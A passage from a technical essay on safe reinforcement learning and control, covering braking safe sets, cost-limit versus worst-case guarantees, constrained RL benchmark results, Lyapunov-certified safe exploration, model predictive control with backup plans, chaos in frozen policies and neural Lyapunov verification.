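The engineer has to include in the state any braking order that has not yet taken effect. Let s be the remaining delay, which is 0.5 seconds until the computer orders braking and then counts down to zero. The set d ≥ vs + v²/(2b) is invariant, provided that the car does not accelerate during the delay. The simpler set d ≥ 0.5v + v²/(2b) is not invariant. If the computer orders braking at 43.3 metres, the car is still doing 20 metres per second at 33.3 metres, which is outside the simpler set, although the car will stop in time.

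Some safety systems check a plan by simulating it a short way ahead. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires the simulation to cover more than the time needed to stop under maximum braking, which is 3.3 seconds for this car. With a two-second simulation, the system would approve full braking that began 30 metres from an obstacle, because the car would have travelled 28 metres without hitting it. But the car would still be moving at 8 metres per second, too fast to stop in the remaining 2 metres.

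The braking set does not account for steering. If the tyres can also provide 6 metres per second squared sideways, the car can move two metres to the side and straighten up within 23 metres. So at 30 metres it may still be able to swerve, but only if the next lane is free. Accounting for that lane adds more vehicles to the state and more assumptions to the proof.

### On average, with high probability or in the worst case

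A guarantee for a given region can hold on average, with high probability, or in every case that the model allows. A limit on average cost permits rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is an average of 25 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 40 and incurs no other cost meets the limit exactly.

Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds only 0.66% of its cost to the total. A policy that crashed at step 500 of every trip would have a discounted cost of 6.6 and easily meet the limit. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that cost limits above zero suit battery use and wear, but not collisions between robots and people.

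Averaging over time can also hide disasters. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that meeting a probability limit on average over a run's steps is necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a program required to be in a safe state 99.9% of the time could fail once in every 1,000-step run and still meet the requirement.

A high-probability guarantee limits the chance that the system enters a forbidden state at any time during a run. Wachi and colleagues use a simple inequality to connect it to expected cost:

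probability of at least one failure ≤ expected number of failures

If the cost counts failures without discounting, a limit of 0.001 on its expected value guarantees that at most one run in 1,000 contains a failure. A limit of 25 guarantees nothing about the probability of failure, because a probability can't exceed 1. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that limiting the expected cost is not equivalent to limiting the probability of failure. If one run in 1,000 enters a forbidden region and stays there for 500 steps, the probability of failure is 0.001 but the expected number of failed steps is 0.5.

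The same inequality turns a failure budget for an hour into one for each decision. Suppose the designer accepts 0.001 failures per hour and the controller makes ten decisions a second. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so the risk per decision can average at most

0.001 / 36,000 ≈ 0.000000028

or about 2.8 in 100 million. The risks add up in this way even if they are not independent. The exploring policy in the previous section had a risk of 0.0005 per decision, which is 18,000 times too high. If 5% of its actions remained random, only about one random action in 1.8 million could be irrecoverable. Even this budget is loose for a large fleet, because 1,000 cars would have about one failure an hour between them.

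When a program estimates its failure probability from data, the estimate can be wrong, which adds a second source of uncertainty. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on how far their algorithm can exceed its limit during training, and they tested the algorithm on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Confidence in the bound falls with every policy update. If the chance of a misleading estimate is one in 10,000 per update, the bound holds throughout 1,000 updates with at least 90% probability. To estimate the failure probability to within one percentage point at that confidence, the theorem requires about 210,000 runs before each update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

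A worst-case guarantee holds for every disturbance up to a stated size. It needs no probabilities, but it no longer holds if a real disturbance exceeds that size. The braking set gives a worst-case guarantee if b is the weakest full braking the car will ever have. If a wet road halves b to 3, the stopping distance doubles to 66.7 metres, excluding any delay.

### How well algorithms keep to their limits

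Benchmarks test whether learning algorithms meet even the weakest of these guarantees, a limit on average cost. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, stayed within the limit in three of the 24 cases. PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a learned penalty for each unit of cost from the reward, did so in 23. But it achieved the highest reward among the safe policies in only two cases. P3O, another algorithm, did so in eight but exceeded the limit in seven.

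An algorithm designed to meet a stronger guarantee does not always meet it. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep the total cost of every run within its limit with probability 1, by adding the remaining cost budget to the state. In the tests by Tomilin and colleagues, a version of this method met the weaker requirement of keeping its average cost within the limit in only six of 24 cases.

Wagner and colleagues used a stricter measure on a different benchmark, Safety Gymnasium. They set the cost limit to zero and counted the episodes without a single violation. Four of their algorithms also appear in the tests by Tomilin and colleagues. The table compares the results, using the Car Goal task, in which a simulated car must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

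| Algorithm | Cases with average cost under 25 | Car Goal episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 45% |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 27% |
| PPO-PID | 79% | 69% |
| P3O | 71% | 52% |

The tasks and limits differ, so the gap between the columns does not measure the effect of the stricter definition alone. Still, a good record on average cost is poor evidence that individual runs are safe. The safest of the 11 algorithms on Car Goal, C-TRPO, had no violations in 89% of episodes, but its average reward was negative. SB-TRPO, which Wagner and colleagues propose, achieved a useful reward with no violations in 66% of episodes. On an easier task, in which a hopping robot must obey a speed limit, SB-TRPO and several others had no violations.

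Wagner and colleagues also raised the cost limit of the existing algorithms from zero to 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms used the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward.

Many of these algorithms violate the safety limit partly because they correct themselves too late. PPO-Lagrangian raises the penalty for unsafe behavior after the policy has exceeded the limit and lowers it after the policy is back within it, so the policy can swing back and forth across the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such oscillations made it hard for most of the algorithms it compared to find a consistently safe policy. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust the penalty with a technique from control engineering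 for rejecting disturbances. This reduced violations by up to 74% but did not eliminate them.

These results come from simulation, where a violation harms nobody. They support using a cost limit for wear or energy consumption, but not as the only protection against an irreversible accident. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes, and even a run without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

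### Who picks the region, and the cost of picking it too small

The formula v²/(2b) does not determine which collisions matter, on which roads the car has to be safe, or how bad the weather may get. Oh and colleagues call the answers to such questions the operational design domain, and describe it as a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers. An engineer who sets b to 6 instead of 3 has decided that the car need not be safe on a wet road, and that decision should not be hidden in a line of code. The operator and the authorities could sensibly choose the forbidden states and the operating conditions, and may also define what counts as a safe stop. The engineer would then calculate the region from which the system can avoid the forbidden states.

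The calculated region is often smaller than it could be. Oh and colleagues note that a control barrier function, a common type of certificate for invariance, generally protects only part of the maximal safe set. A smaller region can still be safe, but staying inside it may require longer gaps between cars, which reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars five metres long drive at 20 metres per second with gaps of 43.3 metres, a lane carries about 1,490 of them an hour. With gaps of 100 metres it carries about 690, and other drivers will probably move into the gaps, which puts the car outside its calculated region.

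Worst-case assumptions about people shrink the region further. Suppose a car must always be able to stop for a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead. With the same brakes and 0.5-second delay, it can't drive faster than 5.3 metres per second, or 19 km/h. That speed may be appropriate outside a school, but it would make the car useless on a main road.

A region that is too small also limits what the program can learn, as strict safety levels did for Moldovan and Abbeel's rover. A large enough region avoids this problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a safety filter is permissive enough, the program eventually performs as well as one trained directly under the same hard safety constraints. Performance suffers when the region excludes safe behaviour that the program needs, so the region is worth enlarging whenever new data can justify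 it.

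## Learning on the real system inside a certified region

A controller that already works in a small region can collect the data that justify a larger region. Berkenkamp and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that certifies a region for the current policy, tries an informative action that can't take the system out of that region, and updates its model of the system with the result. It then looks for a better policy with a larger region. On their self-driving car, the algorithm could experiment with steering and speed only where it can show that the car will return to the middle of its lane. Leaving the region of attraction counts as a failure, and neither a new policy nor an exploratory action may cause one.

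### Two forerunners

An earlier method restricts the program to actions that lower a Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that safety then does not depend on the learning algorithm. If every permitted action lowers the function L by at least Δ, the system reaches the target region within L/Δ steps (rounded up), even if the program picks among them at random. In the one-variable system of the previous sections, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with |u| at most 1, every action from −1 to −0.7 lowers |x| by at least 0.1 when x = 3.

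In practice, Perkins and Barto design several simple controllers by hand, and the program learns when to switch between them. They concede that this may rule out better behaviour. The designer also has to know the dynamics well enough to tell which actions lower the function. If the growth factor were 1.3 instead of 1.2, an action of −0.7 at x = 3 would raise x to 3.2 instead of lowering it to 2.9.

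In *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) dealt with unknown dynamics, but only for a fixed policy. They simulated a 0.15-kilogram pendulum whose motor can't recover it from beyond 30 degrees. The program's initial model left out friction and put the mass at 0.10 kilograms. A motor that can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees could hold the lighter one at 49, and the region calculated from this model included states from which the real pendulum falls. The program instead started from a small region within five degrees of upright and took measurements only inside the region it had certified. After 100 measurements, its estimate of the region of attraction was cautious and contained no unsafe states. The 2017 algorithm also learns a new policy.

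### The decrease theorem

Let v be a smooth candidate for a Lyapunov function, meaning that nobody has yet checked whether it falls at every step. Its *level set* V(c) contains all states other than the target at which v is at most c, like the part of a bowl below a given height. The algorithm rests on a standard theorem. If the dynamics and the policy are continuous and

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every x in V(c),

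then V(c) is a region of attraction. Every step from inside the level set leads to a lower value of v, so the system can't leave, and continuity prevents it from settling anywhere above the bottom.

The condition must hold throughout the level set. If v rises at even one state where v = 2, the certified region can only include states where v is below 2. This limit applies even if the policy performs well at states with larger v, because a trajectory starting from one of them might pass through the state where the condition fails.

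An engineer can try the system's energy or the policy's future cost J as v. Without discounting, J falls at every step by r, the cost of that step. With a discount factor γ, J at the next state is (J(x) − r)/γ, which is lower than J(x) only if r is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the discounted cost as a candidate and run the check to find where it works.

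For the one-variable system, v = x² is sufficient. Its level sets are intervals around zero, and it decreases exactly when |x| does, so the calculations below use |x|.

### A known model plus an unknown error

Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into two parts:

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t))

Here h is a model that the engineer derives from physics, and g is its unknown error. The system is deterministic, but the sensors are noisy. Because g is unknown, the program can only calculate an interval for the next state, and the decrease condition must hold at the interval's worst end.

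Suppose the true growth factor of the one-variable system is 1.2, but the engineer knows only that it lies between 1.1 and 1.3. The model h is 1.2x + u, and the error g is at most 0.1|x| in size. For positive x, the policy subtracts 1.2x or 1, whichever is smaller. For negative x, it does the same with opposite signs. From a large positive x, the next state is at most 1.3x − 1, which is less than x only if x is below 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. The certified region is therefore |x| < 3.33. The policy actually works for |x| < 5, but the engineer can't yet prove it.

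### Confidence intervals from a Gaussian process

In this example the engineer stated the interval, but an engineer can also calculate one from data using a *Gaussian process*. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Each input z to g is a state together with an action. A *kernel* k(z, z′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and so determines how much we learn about one value by measuring the other.

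Suppose that the prior mean is zero, and the program measures the value y at input z₁ with noise of variance s². The distribution at any other input z then has

mean = k(z, z₁) y / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²)

variance = k(z, z) − k(z, z₁)² / (k(z₁, z₁) + s²)

With more measurements, the same formulas apply with vectors and matrices. A common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. Under this kernel, the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before the first measurement. One measurement with noise of 0.1 reduces it to 0.10 at the same input, 0.80 at a distance of 1, and 0.99 at a distance of 2. The interval therefore narrows near the measurement and hardly changes further away.

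The kernel encodes the engineer's beliefs about the error. If the only error is a wrong growth factor, g is proportional to x, and a suitable kernel is 0.0025·x·x′. The growth factor then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and two standard deviations either side of 1.2 give the interval from 1.1 to 1.3. With this kernel, a measurement at any nonzero state narrows the interval at every nonzero state.

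The program assumes that the true next state is within β standard deviations of the predicted one. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the next state is within L_v·β·σ of its predicted value, where σ is the model's standard deviation. For a guarantee that covers all states and all rounds of learning at once, Berkenkamp and colleagues use

β = B + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

In this formula, B is an upper limit on the *norm* of g, which measures how large and irregular g is relative to the kernel. The engineer has to know B in advance. s is now a limit on the noise, γₙ is the most information that n measurements could provide, and δ is the acceptable probability that the intervals are wrong anywhere.

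A small δ is easy to accommodate, because reducing it from one in 100 to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) only from 4.6 to 13.8. Justifying a value for B is much harder, because B depends on the function the program is learning.

### Checking every state with a finite grid

A computer can't check the decrease condition at infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks it on a grid and adds a margin for the gaps. This requires *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a function's output never changes by more than a constant L times the change in its input. Let τ be the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. The upper bound on v at the next state must then be lower than v(x) by more than

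τ × (L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v)

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. The first term covers the difference between the next states of two neighbours, which start from different places and also receive different actions. The last term covers the difference in v between the neighbours themselves.

In the one-variable example, L_v = 1, L_f = 1.3 and L_π = 1.2, so the expression in brackets is 3.86. Grid points 0.02 apart make τ = 0.01 and the margin 0.0386. Under full correction, the guaranteed fall in |x| is 1 − 0.3x, which exceeds the margin only if x is below 3.20. A grid ten times finer raises this limit to 3.32.

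Very close to the target, v can't fall by a fixed margin because it is already smaller than that margin. The algorithm therefore needs an initial policy that the engineer knows is stable in a small set around the target, and it treats that set as certified from the start. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing this policy with the physical model, since most models are accurate near the target.

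The program then searches for the policy and level c that give the largest level set in which every grid point passes the check.

### Choosing the next experiment

The program needs better data to enlarge the region further. It considers all pairs of a state in the certified region and an action for which the upper bound on v at the next state is at most c. From these it picks the pair with the widest interval for v at the next state, because the model's prediction is least certain there.

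At x = 3 in the example, the next state could be as high as 3.9 + u. To keep it below 3.33, exploratory actions must lie between −1 and roughly −0.57. An action of −0.5 might take the system to 3.4, and if the growth factor really were 1.3, no later action could bring it back below 3.33.

The policy has a narrower range of allowed actions than the explorer. At x = 3, it has to make |x| fall for every possible growth factor, which requires an action between −1 and −0.9. An exploratory action may let |x| rise for a step, as long as the system stays where the policy can take over again.

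The interval for the next state is 0.2|x| wide, so the most informative safe experiments are near the edge of the region. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the program applies u = −0.6 at x = 3. It predicts a next state between 2.7 and 3.3. The true next state is 1.2 × 3 − 0.6 = 3, so the system stays at x = 3 and the program can repeat the experiment. After eleven measurements, the interval for the growth factor has shrunk to about 0.02 either side of the estimate. The same precision at x = 1 would take 96 measurements.

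If the measurements average out at the true value, the growth factor now lies between 1.18 and 1.22. The certified region grows to 1/0.22 = 4.55, still inside the true limit of 5. At x = 3 the program may now try anything from −1 to 0.88. Each further round brings the region closer to 5. For example, narrowing the interval to 0.001 either side of 1.2 would certify states up to 4.98.

### What the theorems guarantee

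By Theorem 2, if every grid point in a level set passes the check with its margin, the whole level set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the engineer knows valid Lipschitz constants and that the model's intervals are correct with that probability. It applies to any statistical model with reliable intervals, not only Gaussian processes.

Theorem 3 extends this to a changing policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction in every round. A single δ covers the whole learning process, so the risk does not add up across rounds. If δ is 0.01 and the assumptions hold, there is at most a 1% chance that at least one certificate issued during learning is false.

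Theorem 4 guarantees that no experiment the program chooses takes the system out of the true region of attraction. It also guarantees that, after a finite number of measurements, the program can safely explore at least as much as an ideal explorer that obeys the same safety rules but can learn v at the next state to within ε wherever it may safely go. This also assumes that the engineer knows the bound B, that the program can reach any state in the certified region, and that it can solve the search for the best policy exactly.

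The number of measurements in Theorem 4 is a worst case and can be very large. It grows with the number of safe state-action pairs on the grid and at least as fast as 1/ε². For the one-variable system with 5,000 such pairs, noise of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 800,000 measurements. Eleven were enough above because only one number was unknown, while the theorem covers any error function whose norm is at most B.

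### The pendulum experiment

Finding the best policy exactly is too hard, so Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a simplified method. They trained a neural network to minimise cost, with a penalty wherever the decrease condition failed, and then calculated the trained network's certified region. If the region shrinks, the program can return to the previous policy. This method keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

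The task was to balance a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. As in 2016, the initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region. The new policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy, and the pendulum had never fallen.

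However, the program did not use the β from the theorem, because Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theoretical intervals too conservative. They fixed β at 2 to speed up learning. They also used 2 in their 2016 experiment, although the formula they gave that year would make the intervals more than 480 standard deviations wide on either side after 100 measurements, with δ = 0.01 and an information term of only 1.

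With β fixed at 2, the condition holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states together. A Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. If a model's errors were equivalent to ten independent Gaussian variables, all ten would lie within their intervals only about 63% of the time. The true figure depends on the system, because errors at neighbouring states are usually similar. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can work, but the 1 − δ guarantee of Theorems 2 to 4 did not apply to it.

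### The reviewers' objections

NIPS accepted the paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues and published three reviews of it, one of which recommended rejection. All three reviewers wanted a more demanding test than the pendulum, and one asked for an example of a real system where the algorithm would be useful.

One reviewer complained that the paper played down how much computation the grid requires, which can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Berkenkamp and colleagues reply in the paper that the program can do this calculation offline, because the last certified policy remains safe in the meantime. That removes the time pressure, but a drone would still need far more grid points than any computer can check.

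Another objection was that a learning program can't sample a state and action until it has reached that state, which may take several steps of planning. Reaching a state is easy in the one-variable system. From the target, actions of +1, +1 and +0.36 take the system to 1, 2.2 and 3, and each action is safe for every growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3. With many variables, finding such a route can be as difficult as the original control problem. Theorem 4 assumes that the program can reach the chosen state.

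The remaining criticism concerns abrupt hazards. A reviewer wrote that many real systems are fine as long as nobody pushes a particular button. If the engineer knows where such a hazard is, the certified region can exclude it. If not, the assumption of Lipschitz continuity is false, or true only with a constant so large that the grid check would certify almost nothing. The same reviewer pointed out that the algorithm uses one function for both cost and risk, which makes it hard to describe tasks where the best states are close to the most dangerous ones. In racing, for example, the fastest line through a corner is close to the edge of the track.

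### Planning a way back at every step

*Model predictive control* avoids the grid. The controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues require every plan to end in a small safe set, where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The plan has to reach this set for every model that is plausible under the Gaussian process.

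Suppose the backup controller of the one-variable system works only for |x| up to 1, and the growth factor lies between 1.1 and 1.3. At x = 1, a push of +0.5 would take the system to between 1.6 and 1.8. A full correction would then bring it to between 0.76 and 1.34, and a second one to between −0.16 and 0.74. The system is then back in the safe set whatever the growth factor, so the program may try the push.

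If the program can't find a new plan at the next step, it finishes the old one and then hands over to the backup controller. Because there is always a valid way back, Koller and colleagues can prove that the system obeys its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The program calculates uncertainty only along the planned route, so it needs no grid of the whole region. It can also explore in one continuous run, which answers much of the objection about sampling.

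Longer plans let the system travel further from the safe set, but the uncertainty grows with every step. On a simulated pendulum, four-step plans gave the best exploration, and five-step plans were too cautious.

Koller and colleagues also simulated a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of a rail. They compared their method with a controller that planned for performance, treated the constraints only approximately, and did not guarantee a way back to safety. They ran each setting 48 times. The table shows the share of runs that failed and the cost of the successful runs in the final episode (lower is better).

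| Steps planned for performance | Failures without a way back | Failures with a way back | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With 15-step plans, safety reduced performance only slightly, but with shorter plans the safe controller did badly. Even zero failures in 48 runs rules out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Koller and colleagues also set β to 2, and they designed the backup controller from the true dynamics of the simulated cart, whereas an engineer with a real machine would have to design it from an imperfect model.

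### Continuous runs and hardware

The 2017 algorithm and several later ones could not guarantee that a program would learn enough in one continuous run. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proved such a guarantee for environments with unknown constraints, such as obstacles a car has not yet detected. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to unknown dynamics.

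Their program's plan must return the system to a safe set under every plausible model, but only one plausible model has to predict that the system will pass through an informative state. The program gains information if the system reaches that state, and also if it goes elsewhere, because the difference between the predicted and actual routes shows where the model was wrong. It therefore doesn't need to be able to reach a chosen state exactly. The program always keeps a route back to the safe set, but it normally replans from the system's current state instead of returning.

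Prajapat and colleagues prove that the program stops exploring after a finite time with a nearly optimal policy, and that it stays safe throughout with high probability. They applied the method to car racing and to flying a drone through a gate among obstacles, both much harder than a pendulum. The proof requires an initial safe set and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. It also covers only policies that the program can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, a robot that can clear a ditch with a full jump but would fall in with a shorter one may never discover the full jump.

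Checking a plan against every plausible model takes a lot of computation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead draws a finite number of models from the Gaussian process and enforces the constraints on those. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. The theory requires a conservative number of samples, and far fewer were enough in practice, so this method's proof also doesn't cover the program that people would run.

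*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) deals with models too uncertain to certify any action as safe. The other methods have to fall back on an old plan in this case, but this program explores to find a safe action before the system leaves the safe set. It is provably safe with high probability if it can take measurements fast enough. The paper leaves tests on real systems to future work.

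In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested their algorithm, SOOPER, on real hardware as well as on simulated benchmarks. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data and models the dynamics with neural networks, which makes it practical for larger systems. At every step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it takes the proposed action and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 15, SOOPER can take the action if the estimate is 9, but not if it is 11.

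The estimate is pessimistic because the program adds a penalty wherever its model is uncertain. In training, the program ends each simulated run when the cautious policy would take over, and credits the run with a low estimate of the reward that policy would then earn. Training therefore favors policies that avoid takeovers when they can safely earn more reward themselves.

However, SOOPER's proof shows only that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It doesn't show that the system returns to a target or rule out a rare disaster. The program also resets the system between episodes. The hardware tests therefore support using cautious fallback policies more than they support the original claim about stability.

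With all of these methods, the engineer has to show that the first policy is safe before learning on the real system begins. Koller and colleagues require a backup controller, Prajapat and colleagues an initial safe set, and Wendl and colleagues a policy that already meets the cost limit under every plausible model.

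## Checking a policy that was trained in simulation and then frozen

Many engineers avoid learning on the real system. They let the program explore in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and then freeze the policy, which means that they stop updating it and switch off the exploration noise before they install it. This practice is the strongest objection to the argument for a stability proof, because the argument's first premise is that learning needs exploration, and a frozen policy has stopped learning. If random actions were the only danger, that danger would end before the policy controlled a real system.

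A frozen policy can still be unstable, for instance when the real system differs from the simulator. Suppose a program learns the policy u = −0.25x in a simulator of the one-variable system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). In the simulator, x(t+1) = 0.95x(t), so every deviation shrinks by 5% a step. If the real growth factor is 1.3, the same policy gives x(t+1) = 1.05x(t), and a deviation of 0.1 exceeds 1 within 50 steps, even though the policy never takes a random action.

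Disturbances can also push the system into a state that was rare in training, where the network's output may be little better than a guess. Finally, the reward measures success at the task, not recovery from disturbances, so a policy can earn a high reward and still be unstable, even in the simulator where it was trained.

### Small differences that grow

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) looked for this last kind of instability. They trained three well-known algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, and then tested the frozen policies in the same simulator. They measured how fast two runs draw apart when they start from almost the same state. On average,

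distance after t steps ≈ initial distance × e^(λt)

where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is negative, the two runs converge. If λ is positive but the runs stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic, and a tiny measurement error makes its long-term behaviour unpredictable.

Policies trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the four tasks with legged robots, policies from all three algorithms behaved chaotically. When Young and Pugeault changed the initial angle of a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees, the run diverged from the original after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.169 on a task where the robot only has to stand. At that rate, a small difference doubles about every four steps and grows 10,000-fold in 55 steps.

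A robot whose motion is chaotic may still stay upright, like the car that drifts from side to side without leaving its lane, and most of these policies earned high rewards. We also can't expect a negative exponent from a walking robot. Even a perfectly regular gait has an exponent of zero, because a robot that is slightly ahead in its stride stays slightly ahead.

The reward is a likely cause of the chaos. For a simulated humanoid that has to walk, it depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the arms and legs can move differently every time. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, therefore train a finished policy further with a different reward. They run the policy from 128 starting states, keep the run that earned the most, and then reward the policy for following that run. The new reward is

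1 / (1 + 5.67d²)

where d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the point it should have reached on the chosen run. Perfect tracking earns 1 per step, and a distance of 1 earns 0.15. The table shows some of the results. The highest possible task reward is 1,000.

| Task and algorithm | Exponent before | Exponent after | Task reward before | Task reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
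| Humanoid Walk, SAC | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 920 | 940 |
| Walker Run, SAC | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 759 | 735 |
| Walker Walk, PPO | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 961 | 904 |
| Humanoid Walk, PPO | 0.0117 | 0.0048 | 28 | 4 |

For SAC on Humanoid Walk, the time a small difference takes to double rose from under four steps to about 200. Young and Pugeault explain that the original SAC policies received less reward on the humanoid tasks because their instability often made the robot fall. In this case, chaos did lead to the kind of failure that matters for safety.

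The results for PPO are much weaker. Its exponents fell by a factor of about three at best, and one rose slightly. PPO never learned to make the humanoid walk, yet its exponent on that task was far lower than SAC's from the start, perhaps because small disturbances have little effect on a robot that is already on the floor. A low exponent on its own is therefore poor evidence of safety. Every exponent in the GIFT tests also stayed above zero, and an average over 100 starting states does not prove anything about other starting states.

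The objection therefore fails for legged robots in simulation, at least for these algorithms. It is stronger for simple tasks, where SAC and TD3 were stable without special training. An engineer has to check the particular policy to know which case applies.

### Training a certificate on its own failures

Freezing the policy makes this check easier. The algorithms in the previous section had to recertify a region whenever the policy changed. With a frozen policy the closed loop stays the same, so an engineer can check it once, before installation, and spend days on the computation.

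The check needs a Lyapunov function, and for most systems nobody knows how to write one down. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train a neural network V to become one. They treat time as continuous, so V has to fall at every moment and not just from one step to the next. Its rate of change is ∇V(x)·f(x), where f(x) is now the velocity at which the closed loop moves through state x, and ∇V(x) is the slope of V there. The method is a loop:

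1. A learner adjusts V on a sample of states to reduce the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)), plus V(0)². This penalises V wherever it is negative or rising, and also if it is not zero at the target.

2. A verifier searches the whole region for a counterexample, which is a state other than the target where V is not positive or does not fall.

3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and returns to the first step.

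4. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, V is a certificate.

Suppose a frozen policy pushes a one-kilogram cart with a force of −p − v newtons, where p is the cart's position in metres and v its velocity. A natural first candidate is V = p² + v², whose rate of change is −2v². This rate is zero at p = 1 and v = 0, so the verifier returns that state as a counterexample. The learner then needs a function that also falls while the cart is momentarily at rest, such as V = p² + pv + v². Its rate of change is −V, which is negative everywhere except at the target.

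Chang and colleagues train the policy together with the Lyapunov function V, starting from a standard linear controller. If the policy is frozen, only V can change. The loop may then keep finding counterexamples forever even if the policy is stable, because V may have the wrong form. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) includes a two-variable test system that always returns to its target but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

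### Covering every state with a finite calculation

Testing sample states can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists. A verifier instead calculates bounds that hold for a whole set of states. In Tedrake's example from the first section, x changes at the rate −x + x³, so the function V = ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x⁴. Suppose we want to prove that V's rate of change is negative for every x between 0.1 and 0.9. On that interval −x² is at most −0.01 and x⁴ is at most 0.6561, so their sum is at most 0.6461. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the rate is negative, because the two terms reach their maximums at opposite ends of the interval.

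The program therefore splits the interval and tries again. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the bound is −0.01 + 0.0081 = −0.0019, which proves the condition for every state in that piece. Six pieces, divided at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, are enough to prove it for the whole interval. They are narrowest near 0.9 because x⁴ changes fastest there. This method, called *branch and bound*, also works for boxes in many dimensions.

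The bounds become tighter if the program uses straight lines instead of constants. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which turn an input z into max(0, z). If z lies between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 1, so using only these constants gives max(0, z) − z ≤ 2. But the line (z + 1)/2 lies on or above the unit's output over the whole interval. Subtracting z from it gives (1 − z)/2, which is at most 1, the exact maximum. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which carries such lines through the policy, the dynamics and V, and splits the state space where the bounds are still too loose.

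Chang and colleagues used dReal, a solver for equations and inequalities over real numbers. If dReal reports that there is no counterexample, none exists. Otherwise it returns a state that violates a slightly loosened version of the condition. That state may be a false alarm, but this is harmless because it only gives the learner an extra training state.

Hyperlyve, the program by Yarbrough and colleagues, instead divides the problem by listing all the flat pieces that make up V, which is a ReLU network. On each piece, V is lowest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The slope of V is also constant on each piece, which leaves only the system's own dynamics to bound. Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every piece that fails, which gives the learner many more examples to train on. In one early round of training, it found the first in about two seconds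 and another 220 in the next nine seconds.

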